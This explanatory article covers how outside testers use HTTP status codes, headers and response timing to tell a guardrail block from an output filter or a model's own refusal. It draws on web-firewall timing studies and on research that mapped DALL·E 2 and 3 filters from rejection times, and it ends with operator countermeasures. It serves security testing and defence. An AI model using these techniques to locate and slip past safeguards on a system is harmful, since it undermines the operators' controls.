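# Timing and HTTP Signs That a Request Was Stopped Before It Reached a Language Model

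## What can stop a request before it reaches a model, and what the sender can see

A large language model takes in text, called a prompt, and generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people who use one send their prompts from a browser, app or script to a company's servers. On the way to the model, the prompt passes through other programs, including some meant to reject requests. A sender who gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" therefore knows that the request was refused, but usually not which program refused it.

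When a system refuses a request, the model itself may have declined it, or a guardrail may have stopped it before it reached the model. Developers train language models to turn away certain requests, and a model refusal is text that the model generates like any other. A guardrail is a separate component that checks prompts or answers and can stop them. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that researchers who test live systems from outside often struggle to tell which of the two happened. Besides the wording of the reply, they can use HTTP signals, which are differences in the status code, the headers or the structure of the reply's body, and timing signals, which are differences in how long all or part of the reply takes to arrive.

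### From the client to the model and back

Suppose a customer types a question into the support chat on a shop's website. The shop's application combines the question with its own standing instructions for the model and sends both over the network as one request. Filters on office and public networks can drop or redirect that request before it reaches the model's provider. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that defines how web messages work, notes that they can do so "without the knowledge or permission of message senders". The application may then get no reply, or a reply from equipment unrelated to the provider.

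The request next reaches a gateway, a server that forwards, checks or logs requests between an application and one or more models. The gateway typically checks the application's access key and counts its requests against a quota. A web application firewall, which looks for signs of known attacks on websites, often runs at the same point.

The input guardrail examines what the prompt asks for. Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a tutorial from a maker of monitoring software for AI applications, has code for two kinds in one support assistant. A list of text patterns runs first and catches phrases typical of prompt injection, the attempt to override an application's instructions through the prompt. Where the patterns give an ambiguous result, a second language model judges the message; by Arize's estimate such a judge takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as a pattern check. A guardrail can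 also alter a prompt and let it through. The tutorial's code replaces e-mail addresses and card numbers with placeholders, so the assistant sometimes answers a message that the customer did not quite write. (Some products run the guardrail alongside the model instead of ahead of it.)

A prompt that passes joins a queue for the hardware, unless the service is too busy and rejects it. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates such overload rejections from refusals over content. The model then processes all the prompt's tokens and stores intermediate results for later use. This stage, called prefill, takes time roughly proportional to the prompt's length. The model generates the reply only after prefill, and each token after the first needs another pass through the model. An output filter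 may check the text during generation or once it is complete, and the reply travels back along the same chain.

### Three kinds of stop, one sentence

An upstream block ends a request before the target model processes it. A quota check, an input guardrail or an overloaded queue can cause one, so an upstream block does not imply that anybody objected to the prompt. The term follows Fielding and colleagues, who describe every message as flowing from upstream to downstream. A request passes through the gateway before it reaches the model, so the gateway is upstream of the model. People who run gateways often use the word the other way round and call the model's server "the upstream". In an output block, a filter withholds an answer that the model has begun or finished. In a model refusal, the model itself writes the text that declines the request.

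The code in Arize's tutorial shows how a blocked request, a blocked answer and a refusal by the model can all look the same to the customer. If the injection check fails, the function returns "I can't help with that request." without calling the model. If the later check on the model's finished answer fails, the function discards the answer and returns the same sentence. The model could also generate that sentence itself. The function labels its result "blocked_input" or "blocked_output" and writes the label to the operator's log, but the customer sees the label only if the shop's developers choose to pass it on.

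Those developers are the first people who need the distinction. If a shop's customers complain about refusals, the right fix might be to loosen a filter, rewrite the shop's instructions to the model or pay for a larger quota, depending on where the requests stopped.

Evaluators need to know which component refused a request, because a benchmark can otherwise credit one component with another's refusals. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a benchmark of 480 risky biomedical prompts, therefore reports blocks by the provider separately and counts 93 for GPT-5.6-Sol. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) could identify blocks more easily because they ran the guardrail themselves. Each block replaced the model's reply with a fixed string, so they counted exact copies of the string as blocks and used a second model to identify refusals among the remaining replies. When the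 guardrail received the prompts as an attacker would send them, it stopped 28 to 30 of every 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. An outsider cannot count blocks this way because they do not know the string in advance.

Authorised security testers are usually such outsiders, and they have to report which defence acted. According to *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company Mindgard's own summary of the study by Hackett and Garraghan, a generic refusal is not evidence that a system's guardrails work, because the model behind them may have produced it.

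### What an HTTP reply contains

HTTP is the protocol of the web. A client sends a request, and a server sends back a response that consists of a three-digit status code, a set of header fields and, usually, a body. Here are two invented responses to the same prompt:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/json
Proxy-Status: ExampleGateway; error=http_request_denied

{"error": "I can't help with that request."}
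```

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"reply": "I can't help with that request."}
```

The first line contains the status code. The lines from there to the blank line are headers, each a name and a value, and the body follows. A chat window might display the same sentence for both responses. A program that receives the raw responses can determine that a gateway produced the first, but the second could have come from any of the three kinds of stop.

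The first digit of a status code gives its class: 2 for success, 4 for a fault in the request, 5 for a fault on the server's side. MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference for web developers, lists 400 for a request that the server won't process because of an apparent client error, 403 for a client that lacks permission for what it requested, and 429 for too many requests in a given time. A 500 is a generic server error, and a 503 often comes from an overloaded server. A gateway returns 502 when the server behind it sends an invalid response, and 504 when that server doesn't respond in time.

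HTTP has no status code for a prompt whose content a provider disallows. Services use an existing code, often 400 or 403, which can also mean that the request was malformed or the access key was bad. They may also invent a code. Fielding and colleagues give the example of 471, which a client that doesn't recognize it should treat like a 400.

A 200 status means only that the HTTP exchange succeeded, and returning a refusal counts as success. Mindgard notes that a guardrail block can arrive as a standard 200 with a generic apology.

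Response headers can be more specific than the status code. An intermediary that gets no response from the server behind it often writes the error reply itself, and the status code alone doesn't make clear what happened. *The Proxy-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (Nottingham and Sikora, 2022) defines a header that names the server that handled the response and can add an error type. One type, "http_request_denied", is close to a formal statement that the request was blocked before it reached the model. It means that the intermediary rejected the request under its own configuration or policy and did not forward it. The recommended status code for this type is 403, as Jeffries (2025) noted on a standards mailing list. A sender can't count on finding the header, because it is optional and operators may strip it to avoid exposing details of their internal network.

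The body of a model service's reply usually consists of named fields. One holds the text, and others may hold a token count, the model's name or the reason generation stopped. A gateway that writes its own error message may omit these other fields or use a different layout, so the structure of the body can be a sign that a request was stopped before it reached the model, even when the wording doesn't help.

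When a reply is streamed, the server sends pieces of text as the model generates them instead of sending the whole reply at once. The status code and headers go out before the first piece, so an output filter that blocks the reply at the fortieth token can no longer change the 200 to a 403. Nottingham and Sikora describe the same problem for a connection that breaks midway. Their header can then go only in a trailer after the body, which servers along the way might silently discard. A sender looking for an output block in a stream therefore has to read the body to its end.

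### How long each outcome takes

A simple model covers the timing:

total time = network + guardrail + queue and prompt processing + (tokens × time per token)

If the guardrail blocks a request before it reaches the model, the response time doesn't include the last two terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network round trip takes 0.08 s, the guardrail takes 0.15 s, queueing and prompt processing together take 0.4 s, and the model takes 0.02 s per token. Suppose also that the guardrail's canned message and the model's refusal are both 25 tokens long.

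| Outcome (invented figures) | Before generation | Generation | Total | Tokens in reply | Total ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.63 s | 6.00 s | 6.63 s | 300 | about 0.022 s |
| Model refusal | 0.63 s | 0.50 s | 1.13 s | 25 | about 0.045 s |
| Upstream block | 0.23 s | none | 0.23 s | 25 | about 0.009 s |

The cases are easy to tell apart by their total times. The block arrives 0.9 s before a refusal of equal length, and the two terms missing from the block's total account for all of that difference.

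The last column is much less trustworthy. The model generated both the answer and the refusal at 0.02 s per token, but the refusal looks twice as slow because the 0.63 s before generation is spread over 25 tokens instead of 300. For a reply of n tokens from this model, the column gives 0.02 + 0.63/n s per token. A two-token reply would show 0.335 s per token, and only long replies approach the true value.

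For the upstream block, the quotient is 0.23 s divided by the number of tokens in a prewritten message. No model ran, so the quotient does not measure generation speed, and it changes if an operator makes the message longer or shorter. A ten-token message would give 0.023 s per token, practically the same as the full answer, and a five-token message would give 0.046 s, the same as the model refusal.

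Streaming allows a better measurement. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of generated text, so it takes in the network, the guardrail, the queue and prompt processing. The time per generated token is generation time divided by the number of tokens. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, the chipmaker's documentation for its benchmarking tool AIPerf, has a formula that keeps the two apart:

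time per generated token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (tokens − 1)

In the example, the first token arrives after 0.65 s. The remaining 299 tokens of the answer take 5.98 s and the remaining 24 tokens of the refusal take 0.48 s, or 0.02 s per token in both cases. When a canned message arrives in one piece, almost no time passes between its start and its end, so the time per token is close to zero.

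The formula gives no value for a one-token reply. Without streaming, the first token arrives with the last, so the sender is left with the crude quotient, which Gaikwad calls normalized latency and advises against reporting alone. Definitions also vary between tools. NVIDIA warns that some include the wait for the first token in the average, and AIPerf ignores an empty first piece, while another tool might stop timing the first token there. If the reply carries no token count, the sender has to estimate one from the text, which misses any hidden reasoning the model generated first.

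Output blocks can fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on when the filter acts. If the filter waits for the full 300-token answer and then replaces it with a canned 25-token message, the sender waits at least 6.63 s, or about 0.27 s per token received. Such a long wait for a short message suggests that a filter replaced the answer. If the filter instead checks the text as the model generates it and stops it after 25 tokens, the total is about 1.13 s plus the filter's own delay, which is close to the time for an ordinary model refusal.

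A real guardrail's delay also varies, rather than staying at 0.15 s. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, reports load tests on a single accelerator chip. Nine calls in ten stayed under 100 milliseconds at every load tried, but at 30 requests per second the 99th percentile exceeded 100 milliseconds. The guardrail's design affects the delay more than the load does. The judge in Arize's tutorial is gpt-4.1-mini, the same model as the assistant it protects, and gives a one-word verdict. If such a judge replaced the guardrail in the invented example, with the same 0.4 s for queue and prompt processing and 0.02 s for its one token, an upstream block would take 0.5 s instead of 0.23 s. A language model would have run, but not the one the sender was addressing.

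Queueing time also varies, and Gaikwad notes that under heavy load it can make up most of the time to first token. A single fast reply is therefore weak evidence of a block without a baseline of timings from harmless requests. Gaikwad recommends at least 100 samples to estimate a median and 1,000 to estimate a 99th percentile. The baseline should include some requests that call for very short answers, since these return quickly even when no guardrail stops them. In the example, a single-token "Yes" takes 0.65 s, a tenth of the time of the full answer.

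## Telling blocked from passed requests at web firewalls by response time

Security researchers compared suspect replies with a baseline of harmless ones well before language models had guardrails. In *WAFFle*, Schmitt and Schinzel (2012) did this for ordinary websites behind a rule-based web application firewall, to find out from outside whether a request had got past the firewall to the application, the program that builds the site's pages. They were looking for holes in the rules, but their measurements also show how reliably a sender can use response time to tell a blocked request from one that passed.

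### An error page with two possible causes

Several tools of the time used the content of replies to detect firewalls and blocked requests. Enable Security's *WAFW00F*, for instance, sends a site a normal request, then some that look malicious if the reply doesn't identify the firewall. Schmitt and Schinzel objected that a changed status code doesn't prove a block. Many firewalls "cloak" errors by replacing the application's error messages, which can reveal details of its code, with one generic page. If the firewall returns the same page for blocked requests, a sender who receives it can't tell whether the request was blocked or reached the application and crashed it.

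An error message in the application's own words means that the request reached the application and that nothing rewrote the reply. A normal page also means that the application ran, although the firewall may have removed the suspicious part of the request first. Only the generic error page leaves it unclear whether the request reached the application, and it is the reply that someone investigating a block is most likely to have.

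Some firewalls can still be set up to return the same status code for blocked requests and application errors, though the code varies. The security non-profit OWASP publishes a free rule set for the firewall ModSecurity, and one of its rules replaces a 500 from the application with a 403. In the developers' notes, one developer defends the rule because it keeps attackers from telling a block (403) from a database error (500). The others thought it too strict for general use, and it became part of an optional "paranoia mode". Fortinet, a firewall maker, has an option that turns 403, 404 and all 5XX replies into a generic 500. With these settings, a 403 from the first firewall or a 500 from the second doesn't show whether the request was blocked or the application returned an error.

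Firewalls can also block a reply on its way out, much as an output filter withholds a model's answer. *Anomaly Scoring*, in the OWASP CRS documentation, notes that the application has fully handled the request by then. The sender therefore sees a block page even though the request reached the application.

### The blocking boundary

Timing gets around the error page because a blocked request skips the application's work. Its reply should therefore arrive earlier, by about the time the application needs to process the request. Schmitt and Schinzel turned this into a procedure:

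1. Time *n* requests that are sure to pass, and call the set of timings T.
2. Set the blocking boundary at min(T) − ε. The margin ε allows for the possibility that more measurements would have turned up a slightly faster passed request.
3. Time the suspect request. If the reply arrives before the boundary, count the request as blocked.
4. If the reply arrives at or after the boundary, repeat the measurement until the result is convincing.

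The procedure treats fast and slow replies differently because network delays and busy servers can only add time. One reply that arrives before the application could have done its work is enough to show that the request was blocked, while a slow reply may come from a passed request or a delayed block.

Suppose five harmless requests take 118, 112, 140, 109 and 121 ms. The minimum is 109 ms, and with an ε of 4 ms the boundary lies at 105 ms. Three suspect requests then give these results (all figures invented):

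| Suspect request | Timings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 ms | Blocked |
| B | 131 ms, 57 ms | Blocked; the first reply was late |
| C | 126 ms, 114 ms, 119 ms, 122 ms | Probably passed |

Repeating request C doesn't raise the conclusion about it above "probably", because delays often aren't independent. If they were, and one block in twenty arrived late, the chance of four blocks in a row arriving late would be 1 in 160,000. Morgan and Morgan (2015), in *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical*, describe a test in which response times shifted partway through because their internet provider ended a temporary speed boost. They send the two kinds of request in pairs so that a disturbance affects both.

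The "blocked" verdicts are also less certain than they look. Suppose that ε is zero and that the timings of all passed requests are independent and follow the same distribution. A new passed request is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 timings, so it is faster than the baseline minimum with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is one in six for a baseline of five and about 1% for a baseline of 100. Repetition increases the risk, since a single fast reply is enough for a "blocked" verdict. Over *k* attempts, the chance of at least one false verdict is *k*/(*n* + *k*), or four in nine for the four timings of request C. The margin ε reduces this risk, but a large ε moves the boundary closer to the timings of real blocks, and a sender with only five baseline timings has little idea how large ε should be.

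### What Schmitt and Schinzel measured

The researchers put firewalls in front of phpBB, a discussion forum program, on machines at the French hosting company OVH, and sent the requests from the University of Mannheim in Germany. They ran ModSecurity first on a separate machine and then as a plugin in the web server. In a third setup, they built the attack detector PHPIDS into the application as a library and blocked whatever it scored as an attack. They sent strings typical of attacks to every address and parameter of the forum, in 4,797 requests overall.

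The researchers checked the verdicts by turning off the cloaking. Blocked requests then returned an error message, so the status codes showed whether each request had been blocked or passed.

| Placement of the firewall | Difference between blocked and passed | Correct from one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | 62.63 ms | 95.2% |
| Web server plugin | 81.86 ms | 95.4% |
| Library in the application | 48.22 ms | 96.3% |

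Schmitt and Schinzel expected the library to do worst, but it had the best score despite having the smallest gap. It was also a different product, so the comparison is imperfect. Gaps of this size were evidently large enough to detect over the connection between Mannheim and OVH, and occasional long delays probably caused more of the remaining errors than the size of the gap did.

They were confident that a few repetitions would remove nearly all the errors. That is plausible for late blocks, but not for passed requests with response times below the boundary, and the accuracy figures pool the two kinds of error. The mix of requests also matters, because if a firewall blocks nine requests in ten, a sender who calls everything blocked is right 90% of the time. The 95% accuracy is good evidence of a strong signal, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular fast reply was a block.

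### Fast replies that are not blocks

Schmitt and Schinzel noted that the boundary can differ from page to page, though they used one for the whole forum and met only a few exceptions. Other sites are less uniform. In *Listen to the whispers*, Kettle tried timing techniques on 30,000 live websites and found one site that normally took 170 ms but answered in 90 ms when a header contained a domain name where the site expected an IP address. According to Kettle, the bad value caused an error that cut short a slow lookup of the visitor's location. The request had reached the application, but a boundary based on normal requests would have marked it as blocked.

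A cache, which stores pages for reuse, can also produce a fast reply. On one of Kettle's sites, the same page took 310 ms when the application built it and 22 ms otherwise, with a 200 status both times. Some caches mark their replies in a header, but *Hidden Web Caches Discovery* (2024) reports caches that don't on 5.8% of the 50,000 most popular sites. A cached reply in the baseline instead makes the sender miss blocks, because it lowers the minimum to 22 ms.

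Kettle also found a firewall that spent extra time on more suspicious requests. This works against the sender because the requests most likely to be blocked then take the longest to check. Kettle warns generally that timing readily detects something, but "that something isn't necessarily what you're trying to detect".

The boundary between blocked and passed response times shifts with server load. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the service time, which a request would need on an idle server, from the response time that a sender can measure. In the paper's model, a server divides its capacity evenly among all waiting requests, and the average response time is the service time divided by (1 − load). A page that needs 100 ms of work takes 167 ms on average at 40% load and 333 ms at 70%. If a sender collects the baseline during a busy hour and tests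 the suspect request during a quiet one, a passed request can easily fall below the boundary.

Bozzolan and colleagues then used timing to infer whether a visitor was logged in to each of 13 popular sites. With up to 20 requests per attempt, they were right in 132 of 208 attempts, wrong in 32, and drew no conclusion in the other 44. This is well short of 95%, but the task was harder because the application had produced both of the replies they were comparing, whereas it does no work on a request that a firewall blocks.

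### Hiding the difference

Operators can delay replies to keep senders from detecting blocks by response time. Schmitt and Schinzel dismissed random delays as ineffective, and their procedure shows why. A sender who repeats a request will eventually get a short delay, and one fast reply is enough. Schinzel measured the effect of random delays in a conference talk, *Time is NOT on Your Side*, using a single machine with no network noise. With random delays of up to 10 ms, an observer could still detect a difference of 2 ms from about 16 measurements. The differences at the firewalls were at least 24 times as large.

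Padding every reply to the longest possible processing time would work, but Schmitt and Schinzel considered it impractical because every visitor would have to wait that long. They saw more promise in a delay that the server calculates from the request and a secret value. The same request then always gets the same delay, so repeating it reveals nothing new, and anyone without the secret can't subtract the delay.

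Random delays protect only some requests. If the delays are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the sender's baseline includes a passed request with almost no delay, a block can still be recognized when its delay is shorter than the gap between blocked and passed response times. The exposed share is therefore the gap divided by the maximum delay. In an example from Schinzel's talk, the gap is 250 microseconds and the maximum delay is 1,250, which leaves a fifth exposed. The same protection for the 62.63 ms gap would require delays of up to 313 ms, or about 157 ms on average for every visitor. Schmitt and Schinzel's preferred remedy was to write rules without holes, so that it wouldn't matter if outsiders learned which requests the firewall blocks.

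### The same boundary in front of a language model

A language model usually takes much longer to write an answer than a forum takes to build a page, so the difference in response time between blocked and passed requests is larger. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, measured both outcomes on an assistant that reads security logs. A guardrail first uses a language model to check whether the input contains an attack. If it does, the guardrail returns a canned refusal without calling the main model. Otherwise, the main model answers and a further call checks the answer. Blocked inputs took about 0.5 s and passed ones about 10 to 15 s. This difference is more than a hundred times the largest one in the firewall tests, and a boundary anywhere between 1 and 9 s would separate the two groups.

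Part of this gap comes from the check on the finished answer, which a blocked input also skips. *Safety Beyond the Interface* writes the total delay as a sum:

total = prompt filter + model + response filter + network time for the two filters

This 2026 paper also quotes delays of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for various guard models. When the stages run one after another, a slow prompt filter delays both blocked and passed requests, so they still differ by the time the later stages take. The filter makes this difference harder to measure only if its speed varies from prompt to prompt, as with Kettle's firewall.

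The baseline has to take the same route as the suspect request. When Koutidis and colleagues sent their inputs to the model without a guardrail, the median reply took only 0.31 s, because the model was classifying the inputs and mostly answered "NO". A sender who had built a baseline from those replies would have set the boundary below 0.31 s and missed a typical guardrail block, which took 0.5 s.

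A forum page takes roughly the same time to load on each visit, but a model's response time depends on how much it writes. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) found correlations of at least 0.987 between the number of tokens and the generation time for four models on hardware they controlled. The correlation was only 0.370 for GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet. Response times therefore also differ between tasks. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), median times per turn ranged from 0.26 s for a small local model to 1.74 s for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which put questions about patients' preferences to clinical models, the previous version of Sonnet averaged 8.84 s and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 18.2 s.

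The minimum of the baseline therefore depends on which harmless prompts the sender chooses, and a bad choice makes model refusals look like blocks. In the invented example from the previous section, a 300-token answer took 6.63 s, a model refusal 1.13 s and an upstream block 0.23 s. If the baseline consists of long answers, the boundary lies a little under 6.63 s. The refusal falls far below it, so the sender would wrongly conclude that the request never reached the model. With prompts that call for a one-word answer, the minimum is 0.65 s, and the boundary correctly separates the refusal from the block. The gap between the minimum and the block shrinks from 6.4 s to 0.42 s, which is still at least five times the gap Schmitt and Schinzel had. If the service streams its replies, the sender can apply the boundary to the time to first token instead, which doesn't depend on the length of the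 answer.

Response times from commercial services are very noisy, but most of the noise makes replies slower, so it has little effect on the minimum time. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to several services every hour for five days, with the same limit on answer length. Llama-3.1-405B took anywhere from 6.50 to 449.89 s. An average over those calls would be nearly useless as a baseline, but even the fastest call took 13 times as long as a typical block by the guardrail that Koutidis and colleagues tested.

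## Locating the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from rejection times

At a web firewall, response time showed whether a request had reached the application. If a service has several filters in a row, response time can also suggest which one rejected the request, because a rejection from a later filter takes longer to arrive. In 2023, Deng and colleagues compared the response times of two chatbots and inferred that the services checked the chatbots' output and not the users' input. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used rejection times to map the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, OpenAI models that generate images from text. Generating an image takes several seconds, so a rejection that arrives after one second can't have come from a check on the finished image.

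### Where a filter can sit

DALL·E 2 converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an image model draws from the embedding. In DALL·E 3, a language model first rewrites the prompt into a longer description. Villa and colleagues consider four places where such a system can stop a request:

- the rewriting model, which can itself decline a prompt (DALL·E 3 only)
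- the text of the prompt or, in DALL·E 3, of the rewritten prompt
- the embedding, which a filter can compare with embeddings of known harmful content
- the finished picture, which an image classifier can check

If the image model counts as the target, a rejection after a check on the finished picture is an output block, and a stop at any earlier point is an upstream block. A refusal by the rewriting model is then both a model refusal and an upstream block.

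### Two speeds of rejection in DALL·E 2

The researchers chose 25 words that DALL·E 2 rejected and paired each with a control prompt, which the system also rejected. They alternated between word and control to even out brief slowdowns, and took the median of five timings for each. The rejections for all 25 words came back within 0.25 s. The controls all took longer, and their times varied much more.

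A t-test on the difference gave t(48) = −8.31 (p < 0.001), and the 48 degrees of freedom fit a comparison of two groups of 25 medians. The paper reports a total of 100 requests, but five requests for each member of 25 pairs make 250. The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a smaller repeat of the experiment with five pairs, and its stated total of 50 requests does match five per member. The discrepancy in the paper's total hardly affects the result, because the two groups of medians didn't overlap.

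Villa and colleagues conclude that a list of forbidden words (a blocklist) stops the 25 words and that a slower filter after it stops the controls. They suggest that the slower filter compares embeddings, which take longer to compute than a list takes to search, but they could not observe how it works.

The measurements show two speeds of rejection, which is good evidence for two checks but weaker evidence for their order. Suppose the blocklist takes 0.1 s and the other check takes 0.6 s (invented figures). The controls come back after 0.7 s if the checks run in sequence, or after 0.6 s if both start together. An outsider who doesn't know how long the slower check takes can't tell these arrangements apart.

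### The fastest and slowest rejections from DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, the researchers used OpenAI's API to send prompts in 27 languages designed to trigger the filters, and plotted the response times of 3,329 requests. Most rejections arrived within 5 s, with a small rise near 12.5 s, slightly after the most common time for a finished picture. Because the API's error messages were generic, the delay was the main clue to where a request had stopped.

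Villa and colleagues attribute the early rejections to filters on the text and the late ones to a filter on the finished picture. The timing of the rise supports this explanation, because a filter can't check a finished picture before it exists. An overloaded server could also delay an ordinary text rejection by ten seconds, though such delays would more likely be scattered than clustered around one time. The rise was slight, however, and the paper gives no statistical test for it.

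OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, confirms that both kinds of filter existed. It lists text classifiers, blocklists and image classifiers that can block a picture before the user sees it. It also describes another cause of slow replies. If a classifier flagged a picture as too sexual, the system resubmitted the prompt with a setting that steered the model away from such content. The user could then wait while the system generated two pictures and receive an acceptable one, without any sign that a filter had acted.

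DALL·E 3's fastest rejection in a set of 4,001 requests took 1.07 s, about 0.9 s longer than DALL·E 2's fastest, which took 0.14 s in a set of 274. The difference in sample size can't explain this gap, because a larger set offers more chances of an unusually fast reply.

The researchers offer two explanations for the extra time. The filter may run after the rewriting model, so that every rejection includes the time for rewriting, or it may run before the model and be slow. The fastest rejection time alone can't show which explanation is right. It would be 1.07 s if rewriting took at least 0.97 s and the filter took 0.1 s (an invented split), but also if a filter in front of the model took 1.07 s by itself.

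Villa and colleagues favour the view that the filter comes after rewriting, because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted it unchanged, or the reverse. A language model usually words its output differently each time, so a filter applied to the rewritten prompt would usually receive different text on each attempt. But the results could also vary because the rewriting model itself refuses inconsistently, or because a filter placed before it is also a language model. The changing results therefore suggest that a language model affects the decision, but they don't show where the filter is.

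OpenAI's list of safeguards gives some support to the idea that a filter runs before the language model. According to the system card, the text classifiers examined messages between ChatGPT and its users, which include the prompt as the user typed it. But the card predates the experiments and says the API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards, so it doesn't settle the order of checks in the API.

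A better test would vary the length of the rewritten prompt. If the filter runs after rewriting, each additional token should delay the rejection by the time the rewriting model takes to generate it. If the filter runs before rewriting, the length shouldn't affect the rejection time.

### Sorting 40 error messages in ChatGPT

While ChatGPT prepared a picture, it streamed the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it, and marked the end of the text. This let Villa and colleagues time the rewriting (from the first token to the end marker) separately from the drawing (from the end marker to the picture). They reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it in October 2024.

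Their baseline used harmless prompts from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with captions. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. Over 362 runs, a threshold of 4.8 s best separated the rewriting times from the drawing times. Drawing always took longer than that, and rewriting took less in all but five cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of cases found, was 0.99 out of 1.

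The 4.8 s threshold separates short stages from long ones, but the switch from rewriting to drawing doesn't happen at that moment in every request. The threshold is also specific to GPT-4o, since a slower rewriting model would probably need a higher one. The researchers scored the threshold on the same runs they had used to choose it, so its score of 0.99 may be slightly too high. The effect should be small because they had only one number to choose.

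They then collected 40 error messages that DALL·E 3 had returned to ChatGPT and compared their timing with the threshold.

| Internal error message | Timing | Inferred source |
|---|---|---|
| The request broke the content policy | Mainly before 4.8 s | Filter on the text |
| The user was requesting images too quickly | All before 4.8 s | Check of the user's quota |
| DALL·E had an error while generating images | All after 4.8 s | Filter on the finished picture |

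The quota messages are a useful check on the method. A service has little reason to generate an image before checking the quota, and these errors did arrive early.

The inference about the late errors is weaker. The error message is worded as a technical fault, and a real fault during drawing could also arrive late. The researchers used prompts meant to provoke filters, which makes a filter plausible, but ruling out ordinary failures would require knowing how often harmless prompts produce the same error. Early replies are stronger evidence, as with the blocking boundary at web firewalls, because a late error shows only that there was time to draw a picture.

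The messages are also evidence about the order of the filters. ChatGPT received them from DALL·E 3 after sending it a finished prompt, so in this interface even the early content-policy errors came after rewriting. This evidence is more direct than the 1.07 s minimum, but it applies only to the filter that produced those errors. Another filter could have checked the user's own message first.

The user never saw these internal messages, which contained instructions for ChatGPT to explain the failure in its reply and include a set phrase, such as "content policy" or "issues". ChatGPT generated this reply at its normal speed, although another component had made the decision to block the request. The set phrases were therefore a better clue than the time per generated token, which alone would have suggested a model refusal.

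### The retired models and their successor

OpenAI no longer serves DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3 through its API. Its *Deprecations* page lists 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for both. Microsoft had already retired DALL·E 2 on Azure, its cloud platform, on 27 January 2025. In *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)* (Nico, 2026), a Microsoft moderator told a customer that the retirement date for DALL·E 3 was 18 February 2026, with a possible six-month extension for existing customers.

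ChatGPT kept the DALL·E name for longer. OpenAI scheduled its official DALL·E tool there to retire on 30 August 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, but newer models had already replaced the technology behind it, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* (2026). Microsoft's Bing Image Creator still offered DALL·E 3 in November 2025, as Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) shows. Its default is now one of Microsoft's own models, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, though DALL·E 3 may still be in the menu.

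The original API experiments can't be repeated, but Villa and colleagues published their data, with the harmful prompts replaced by codes. While the models were still in service, the researchers warned that the average times could change as OpenAI updated the models. The thresholds of 0.25 s and 4.8 s are therefore historical values and shouldn't be applied to other image models.

OpenAI has published the positions of the filters for a successor to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which researchers had to infer for the earlier models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can refuse a request before it goes to the image model. A separate monitor then checks the text and pictures that enter the image tool, and later the picture it produces. OpenAI calls both of the monitor's checks "downstream blocking", although a stop at the tool's input is an upstream block.

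The card's test results also suggest how often to expect late rejections. With prompts designed to break the rules, the standard mode produced 685 pictures that did so. The prompt check alone would have caught 529 of them, and the prompt and image checks together would have caught 658. If the prompt check runs first, the image check catches the remaining 129, or about 20% of the blocks. In the mode where the model reasons before drawing, the same calculation gives 184 of 406 blocks, or about 45%. A working prompt filter would therefore produce a small group of late rejections like the one in the DALL·E 3 data, but the size of that group can vary considerably within one product.

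### Six countermeasures

Villa and colleagues propose six measures for operators. Some hide the timing, and others deal with weaknesses elsewhere in the system:

1. **Delays that imitate successful replies.** The service picks a time at random from the distribution of successful replies and holds a rejection until then.
2. **Redaction after use.** The service doesn't return the rewritten prompt, and deletes it from the conversation's context once the image model has used it.
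3. **Coverage of more languages.** A translation step lets filters work on languages that they handle well.
4. **A cache of rejections.** The service remembers a rejected prompt for a limited time and rejects repeats immediately.
5. **Less information for the client.** The browser or app receives only what it needs, without internal messages or stage markers.
6. **The same filters on every model.** Older models get the newer filters too, so that comparing two models reveals less.

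The researchers reject a simple random delay because repeated requests defeat it, as they do at web firewalls. Suppose that one filter takes 0.2 s and another 0.45 s, and that the service adds a random delay of between 0 and 2 s (all figures invented). A single reply is weak evidence of which filter acted, but over many replies the added delay averages 1 s for both, so the average reply times approach 1.2 s and 1.45 s. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is the standard deviation of the delay multiplied by √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of requests for each filter. The standard deviation here is 0.58 s, so with 100 requests for each filter the standard error is about 0.08 s, a third of the gap between the filters.

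The fastest reply is even more informative, since the shortest of 100 such delays averages about 0.02 s. Villa and colleagues point out that late filters therefore still have a higher minimum rejection time than early ones.

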